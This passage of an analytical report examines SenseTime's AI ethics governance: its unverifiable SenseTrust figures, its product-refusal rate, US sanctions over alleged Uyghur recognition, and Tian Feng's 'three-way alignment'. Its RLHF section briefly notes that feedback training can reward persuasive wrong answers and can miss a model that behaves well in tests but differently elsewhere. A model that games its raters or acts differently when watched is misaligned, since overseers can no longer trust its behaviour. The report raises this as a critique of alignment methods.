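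SenseTrust, the set of governance tools from the same white paper, is meant for other companies as well as for SenseTime itself. The company compared it to a fuse that protects an electrical appliance. The tools remove personal details from data, test models for weaknesses, block suspicious inputs, and detect and trace faked media. SenseTime gave several figures for them:

- over 99% accuracy in detecting deepfakes on mainstream test datasets
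- over 90% accuracy in tracing a fake to the method that produced it, across more than ten common methods
- over 99% accuracy in recovering a watermark after cropping, compression and similar changes
- at more than ten banks, a success rate in blocking attacks over 20% higher than that of similar products

SenseTime didn't name the datasets or the rival products, so nobody can rerun the white paper's comparisons. Without a false alarm rate, readers also can't tell much from the headline figure about how well the detector would work in everyday use. Suppose a detector is right 99% of the time about both real and fake clips, and one clip in a thousand is fake. Among 100,000 clips, it would catch 99 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 999 real ones. A bank might accept ten false alarms for each fake caught, but a court could not treat a flag as proof.

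### The 10% refusal figure

SenseTime says in its white papers that it publishes them partly so the public can "understand and supervise" its ethics work. The most useful figure for that purpose is in the 2021 report, where SenseTime wrote that it had reviewed 100% of proposals for new products and refused 10% on ethical grounds.

If the figure is right, the committee has real power, because refusing one proposal in ten costs a company money. But SenseTime didn't say how many proposals there were, so 10% could mean two products or fifty. It didn't name the refused products or explain why they were refused. It counted from "the date of release" without saying what was released. Even with a full count, a low refusal rate can mean either that reviewers are lax or that teams have learned what not to propose.

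The 2022 and 2023 white papers contain no such rate, so readers can't tell from them whether the reviews became stricter or looser. They also don't describe any refused or withdrawn products.

By 2022 SenseTime held certificates under three international standards for information security and the protection of personal data. These show that an outside auditor has examined how the company manages data, but they don't cover the decision to sell a product. SenseTime's 2021 report also mentions an independent audit of the report itself by a firm called BV, marked "planned" in brackets. The company joined the foundation behind the AI Verify toolkit in 2023, but published no results from the toolkit in that year's white paper or the 2025 handbook.

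### The US listings

The US government has made the most serious accusation against SenseTime's products. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put SenseTime on its Entity List, which bars listed companies from buying American technology without a licence. The same action covered seven other Chinese technology firms and twenty government bodies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *U.S. Blacklists Eight Chinese Technology Firms Over Alleged Human Rights Issues* (2019). Fortune (2019) reported that the department linked all 28 to a "campaign of repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang.

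The Treasury followed on 10 December 2021 by banning Americans from trading SenseTime's shares. SenseTime was due to price its initial public offering that day, according to Fortune (2021). It postponed the offering and listed in Hong Kong on 30 December.

The U.S. Department of the Treasury gave its evidence in *Treasury Sanctions Perpetrators of Serious Human Rights Abuse*, the press release announcing the decision. It accused Shenzhen Sensetime, a wholly owned subsidiary, of developing face-recognition programs that can determine a person's ethnicity, with a particular focus on Uyghurs. It also said the subsidiary had highlighted in patent applications its ability to identify Uyghurs wearing beards, sunglasses and masks.

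Patent applications are good evidence of what a company claims its technology can do, because they are public and come from the company itself, but they don't show that any police force used it. The Treasury gave no dates for the applications, so they may be older than the ethics committee. It also described a police computer system in Xinjiang that tracks Uyghurs, but didn't say that SenseTime had supplied it. The share ban didn't depend on proving the accusation, because it was legally enough that SenseTime owned a company that operated, or had once operated, in China's surveillance technology sector.

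SenseTime replied the next day in its *Company Statement* (2021), calling the accusations "unfounded" and the result of "a fundamental misperception of our Company". It said it had complied with the law in all material respects wherever it did business, and that its ethics council ensured strict adherence to recognised ethical principles. It didn't mention the patent applications or say whether it had ever built a program to recognise Uyghurs. Compliance with local law is a weak defence because the accusation is about surveillance by the Chinese authorities themselves.

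SenseTime's own scale is a better basis for an answer. A program that picks out members of one ethnic group for the police would conflict with the human-centred principle, which calls for using technology without bias, so it would seem to belong in E4 even if the law allows it. This is again an inference, because SenseTime doesn't discuss ethnicity recognition in its ethics reports. If the committee had refused or withdrawn such a program, SenseTime's strongest reply would have been to publish the decision. The company has cited the committee as its assurance but hasn't shown what the committee decided.

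### The system in 2025

The December 2025 handbook describes the procedure most clearly. A product team now opens a ticket on an internal platform and fills in a checklist, and the ethics staff assign a level. The team must redesign or abandon an E4 product. For E1 to E3, the ethics staff issue a second checklist for the development stage and approve the release only if the answers satisfy them. After the sale, they follow up on every E3 product, such as the metro gate. They follow up on an E2 product, such as the chess robot, only if they pick it at random or have particular concerns about it. They can ask for documents or for help in surveying customers.

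SenseTime is inconsistent about how it reviews products at the lower risk levels. In one passage it writes that low-risk products rely on self-checks, medium-risk products get spot checks, and only high-risk products go through the full review. In its step-by-step account, everything from E1 up needs approval before release. The lighter version would be a sensible use of limited staff, but weaker than the 2022 rule that every AI product gets three reviews. SenseTime has also changed its account of the history of its principles. It now dates "human-centred, sustainable, controllable" to 2017, although its 2020 white paper had four different principles.

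SenseTime now has separate rules for large models, with limits on data and content, as well as for data collection, leaks of personal information, suppliers and the committee's outside members. In January 2025 it also passed a pilot certification for ethics committees that China's science ministry and market regulator had launched together. This is stronger evidence that the committee exists and follows a set procedure than the company's own description. However, SenseTime doesn't say in the handbook what the certifiers examined, and a certificate for a management system doesn't show that the committee makes good decisions.

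SenseTime publishes less about results than it did in 2021. The handbook has about forty pages and many photographs of meetings and awards, but it doesn't give the number of reviews, the refusal rate or an example of a product that failed. The company's aims for 2026 and 2027 include publishing reports on its ethics reviews and sharing the difficulties it meets. The ethics governance figure in the highlights of its 2025 sustainability report, *2025 年可持續發展報告* (2026), is the number of AI ethics standards it has helped to draft, which is more than 80.

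Review figures would be most credible in SenseTime's sustainability reports, because the directors vouch for those. In the *Sustainability Report 2024*, for example, they declare that the report contains no false records, misleading statements or material omissions. SenseTime could publish a small table each year showing the number of proposals, refusals and withdrawals at each level, without naming any customers.

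## How did Tian Feng present the approach, and how was it received?

Tian Feng made a different case for SenseTime's approach each time he presented it. In Singapore in 2021 he spoke about educating the public and meeting the UN's development goals. In Shanghai in 2022 he spoke about technical testing, and in his 2023 letter he wrote about "alignment". He doesn't use the phrase "balanced development" in the letter or in the remarks SenseTime quoted from the two events. The honours SenseTime cites for its ethics work also have little to do with balanced development, since they were mostly for an earlier white paper, certified management systems and work in industry bodies.

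### Singapore, November 2021

SenseTime launched the 2021 report at a summit on Chinese and Singaporean innovation during SFF x SWITCH, a week-long technology festival in Singapore. The summit's hosts included AIII, the think tank of James Ong, a co-author of the report. In its English press release, SenseTime (2021) quoted Tian as saying that people may face new risks as AI enters daily life, and that the company was committed to educating the industry and the public. He also promised technology that would help with the pandemic, climate change and the UN goals.

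The release changed the meaning of "balance" for foreign readers. In it, SenseTime asked institutions, companies and individuals to recognise "the balance between innovation and ethics", whereas the Chinese report described a balance among civilisations. The release also omitted Samuel Huntington's eight civilisations, the right to development and Chinese-made chips. Its version of balance is closer to the definition SenseTime adopted in Chinese ten months later.

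SenseTime also illustrated its three principles differently.

| Principle | Example in the English release | Examples in the Chinese report |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainable development | Load forecasting at a power grid company | Inspection of power equipment, medical imaging, AI lessons in schools |
| Human-centred | A mixed-reality centre at an animation event | Lung scans for Covid-19, tourism and entertainment, face-recognition gates on the Chengdu metro |
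| Controllable technology | Research on medical data privacy with Rutgers University | Data protection, tests of algorithms and chips, the same Rutgers research |

Face recognition, then one of SenseTime's main technologies, doesn't appear in the English release. The company was preparing to sell shares and was already on a US trade blacklist, which may explain the omission. The animation event was a safer example than the metro gates, but it has little to do with human rights or privacy, the concerns SenseTime listed under that principle.

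SenseTime presented its research with Rutgers differently in English and Chinese. In the method, hospitals keep their scans while a central program learns to produce artificial ones. Software at each hospital compares these with the real scans and reports how far off they are. Researchers can then train other models on the artificial scans without collecting patients' data. In English, SenseTime presented this as privacy protection. Its Chinese report recognised the same benefit but introduced the work as a way to secure independent control over AI technology, which is an odd way to describe a joint project with an American university.

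SenseTime's English and Chinese accounts of its power grid work are harder to reconcile. In English, the company wrote that infrastructure companies had widely adopted its technology, and that China Southern Power Grid used its mixed-reality platform, SenseMARS, to review load forecasts. In Chinese, it described a pilot with the same grid company in which augmented-reality glasses guided inspectors around a converter station. These may be separate projects, but a mixed-reality platform is an unusual tool for forecasting demand.

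On the same day, SenseTime released a set of "Best Practice Cases" that it called the first in the market to document positive developments in AI. It also kept an internal library of more than a hundred ethics cases from around the world, both good and bad. The bad ones would have been more useful to other companies because they show what a review needs to catch.

### Shanghai, September 2022

Tian presented the 2022 white paper at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference. According to SenseTime, he said that AI governance had reached a "Stage of Implementation" and called on companies and their stakeholders to become more transparent by testing their systems. He named "responsible and verifiable AI" as SenseTime's next goal and said it would help the industry make its products more trustworthy.

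This message was more practical than the one in Singapore. It also had a commercial side, since SenseTime described public trust as a key step in "unleashing the potential of AI". The company's English account of the speech leaves out the new definition of balanced development and the comparison with an engine and a steering wheel. The word "balanced" appears there only in the white paper's title.

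Testing alone doesn't bring transparency. A year later, SenseTime tested its large models but showed the results only to recipients it had selected.

### The 2023 letter and "three-way alignment"

Tian addressed his letter to people who work on large models. He began with the economy: humanity has already picked the low-hanging fruit, and new technology is the ladder to the rest. AI could improve environmental management and create industries and jobs, while ethics could help to narrow the digital divide. He then set out three kinds of alignment (三维对齐):

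- **Machines with people (人机对齐).** An AI system's goals should match its users' intentions, and its ethics should match human values, social customs, law and policy.
- **People with one another (人人对齐).** Societies with different cultures, economies and stages of development should form a shared system of values based on respect, tolerance and understanding.
- **People and technology with the environment (人类、科技与环境对齐).** Technology companies should follow environmental ethics, protect ecosystems and support sustainable energy.

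In AI research, "alignment" usually means getting a system to do what its designers or users intend, or to act on suitable values. Only Tian's first kind of alignment fits that meaning. He mentions one technique for achieving it, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to give answers that the second scores highly.

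Tian wanted developers to combine this with a checklist of risks, especially bias in the training data and in how people use the product. Problems that came up in testing or use would lead to corrections, new items on the checklist and better principles. He compared this to how human values have changed through history. Later in the white paper, SenseTime reports a similar practice. It fed the results of its safety tests back into the reinforcement learning of its SenseNova models, which at the time were open only to invited testers.

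Such a loop can correct faults that people notice. It is much weaker when raters prefer a persuasive answer to a correct one, because training then rewards the fault. It can also miss a model that behaves well in tests but differently elsewhere. Tian does not discuss either problem, though both are central to technical alignment research.

He also doesn't say what should happen when the things a machine has to match conflict. For example, a user may ask a chatbot a political question that Chinese law discourages it from answering. A refusal would match law and policy but not the user's intention, and the user's values might differ from both. Developers have to settle such conflicts before they can tell raters which answer to prefer.

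### Whose values?

The second kind of alignment addresses part of this problem. Tian was right to treat disagreement among people as a separate problem, because a developer who wants a model to follow human values has to decide whose values to use, however good the training methods are. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel similarly distinguished the technical task of putting values into a system from the task of choosing them.

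His solution is less convincing. He returned to Huntington's eight civilisations but called for a "unified" system of values (统一价值观体系), whereas the 2021 report had let countries set their own standards. The two positions are compatible if the shared values are only respect and tolerance. But a developer couldn't use values that general to decide how a chatbot should answer questions about religion, sexuality or protest, where societies disagree most.

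Tian expected the UN's Global Digital Compact, which Secretary-General António Guterres had proposed in 2021, to provide the common framework. Tian hoped for a first global consensus in 2024, and UN members adopted the compact that September. It is a non-binding agreement on matters such as internet access, data and human rights online, so it gives governments a basis for cooperation but falls well short of a single system of values.

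The third kind of alignment is a call for corporate responsibility. It would matter for large models if it led companies to publish how much electricity and water their training uses, or to limit that use. Tian refers to China's carbon targets and to investors' environmental standards but does not require companies to do either. Calling this "alignment" could mislead, since a company could cut its emissions without making its chatbot any safer.

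Some of Tian's evidence is also unreliable. He cites the McKinsey Global Institute, the consultancy's research arm, as saying that AI is changing society ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution did, at 300 times the scale. But those figures, published in 2015, described the combined effect of four trends, including the growth of cities and ageing populations. He also quotes a warning about humanity's "ecological footprint" from *The Limits to Growth*, the Club of Rome's 1972 report, but researchers didn't coin that term until the 1990s. The quotation probably comes from a later edition.

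Tian used international language with Chinese-language readers as well as foreigners. In the letter, which he wrote in Chinese, he drew on the UN, Harvard, McKinsey and a saying he credited to Churchill. He also used the Chinese government's phrase "community with a shared future for mankind" (人类命运共同体), and said AI governance should be responsible to that community.

### After SenseTime

By early 2026, Tian was running a different institute. He focused on growth when he answered an unnamed Fortune Global 500 company's questions about AI trends, bottlenecks, business data and robots. He predicted that AI would generate 70% of the video on the internet by 2030 and meet 80% of software development needs on its own. He named computing power, energy and training data as the limits on progress. His answers don't cover regulation or ethics reviews, and they don't mention balanced development. The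 Chinese and English versions of his answers make largely the same points, unlike the two accounts of the 2021 report.

This is weak evidence that he dropped the idea, because the company didn't ask about governance. The change of emphasis is clearer on subjects he had written about before:

- **Energy.** In 2023 Tian treated sustainable energy as an ethical duty of AI companies. In 2026 he treated energy mainly as a bottleneck, to be overcome with batteries and eventually solar satellites. He expected AI to use 10% of the world's electricity by 2030, far above the International Energy Agency's 2025 projection of about 3% for all data centres.
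- **Work.** The 2023 white paper, which he co-wrote, lists lost jobs among the risks of generative AI and mentions the protests of Hollywood screenwriters. In 2026 he expected robots to take over repetitive and dangerous work and free people for more creative jobs.
- **Faked media.** The white paper covers the detection and labelling of AI-generated video at length. In 2026 he expected such video to come close to human productions, but he didn't mention labels or fraud.

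Other people now make SenseTime's case for ethics. The foreword to the company's December 2025 brochure is by Zhang Wang, a vice-president who chairs the ethics committee. Zhang calls ethical governance an integral part of strategy and daily operations, and more than an added constraint. He also calls it a foundation of the company's competitiveness and of trust in its brand. This position is easier to defend than balance because it gives managers a business reason to accept reviews. But they lose that reason when an unethical product would be profitable and nobody would find out.

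### Xue Lan's praise and his later views

The best-known endorsement comes from Xue Lan, the Tsinghua professor who joined SenseTime's board less than a month after the Singapore launch. In the closing words of the 2021 report, he says that the aims of AI governance keep changing because the technology moves so fast. He welcomes SenseTime's work with the wider industry and its efforts to guide AI towards doing good and benefiting everyone, but he doesn't comment on the theory of balance, the three principles or any product.

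Tian took a more cautious line on AI in a July 2026 interview with the People's Daily, which the China newsletter Pekingnology (2026) published in English. He called loss of control the most worrying kind of AI risk, ahead of misuse and AI's wider effects on society. He said humanity had to keep ultimate control and avoid the stage at which AI improves itself without human engineers. He also said that society can't simply let the companies developing large models push it along.

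Xue didn't mention SenseTime in the interview, but his comments are hard to reconcile with its 2023 white paper, on whose editorial board he sat. The white paper asked policymakers to concentrate on present risks and described a decade in which each technical breakthrough had sped up governance. Xue said that governance tends to lag behind technology, and that advance preparation is essential because past experience won't solve new problems. His views may have changed as the models improved, or he may never have agreed with everything in the white paper. His place on the editorial board doesn't necessarily mean that he endorsed its arguments.

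Other praise in the 2021 report is about products and comes from people who worked with the company. A manager at SenseTime's partner on the Chengdu metro praised the improvement for passengers. Dimitris Metaxas, whose Rutgers centre took part in the privacy research, called SenseTime's medical-imaging platform a useful tool for radiologists. Both were well placed to judge how the products worked, but they were not assessing SenseTime's ethics.

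### Awards, standards and the UN listing

The 2023 white paper lists what SenseTime calls major recognition for its work on AI governance: its privacy certificates, its invitation to join Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, and two other items.

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) gave SenseTime an award in 2022 as an "outstanding contributor" to trustworthy AI. The AIIA has its secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute whose eastern branch had founded a computing alliance with SenseTime in 2021. The award suggests that SenseTime was active and well regarded in the industry, but it recognized contributions to the field and doesn't show how the company's products performed.

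SenseTime's roles in writing standards are better evidence of its standing. By 2021 it chaired a face-recognition working group at the IEEE, the international engineering association, and was deputy head of China's national working group on trustworthy AI. It supplied a Chinese expert to an international standards group on the same subject. Other specialists evidently took it seriously enough to work under its leadership. But these positions also let SenseTime help write the rules for products it was selling, so they show its influence more than its good conduct.

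The second item is the UN guide's listing of the 2020 white paper. SenseTime mentioned this listing when it launched its first report on balanced development, but the guide came out five months before that report, so the listing can't count as support for the idea.

SenseTime's description of the listing also varied. In the Chinese report, it called the 2020 paper one of the main references from the private sector. In the English release, it left out the private-sector qualification and wrote that the UN had selected the paper as one of its "key publication references". By 2023 it said only that the guide had included the paper, the most cautious of the three descriptions.
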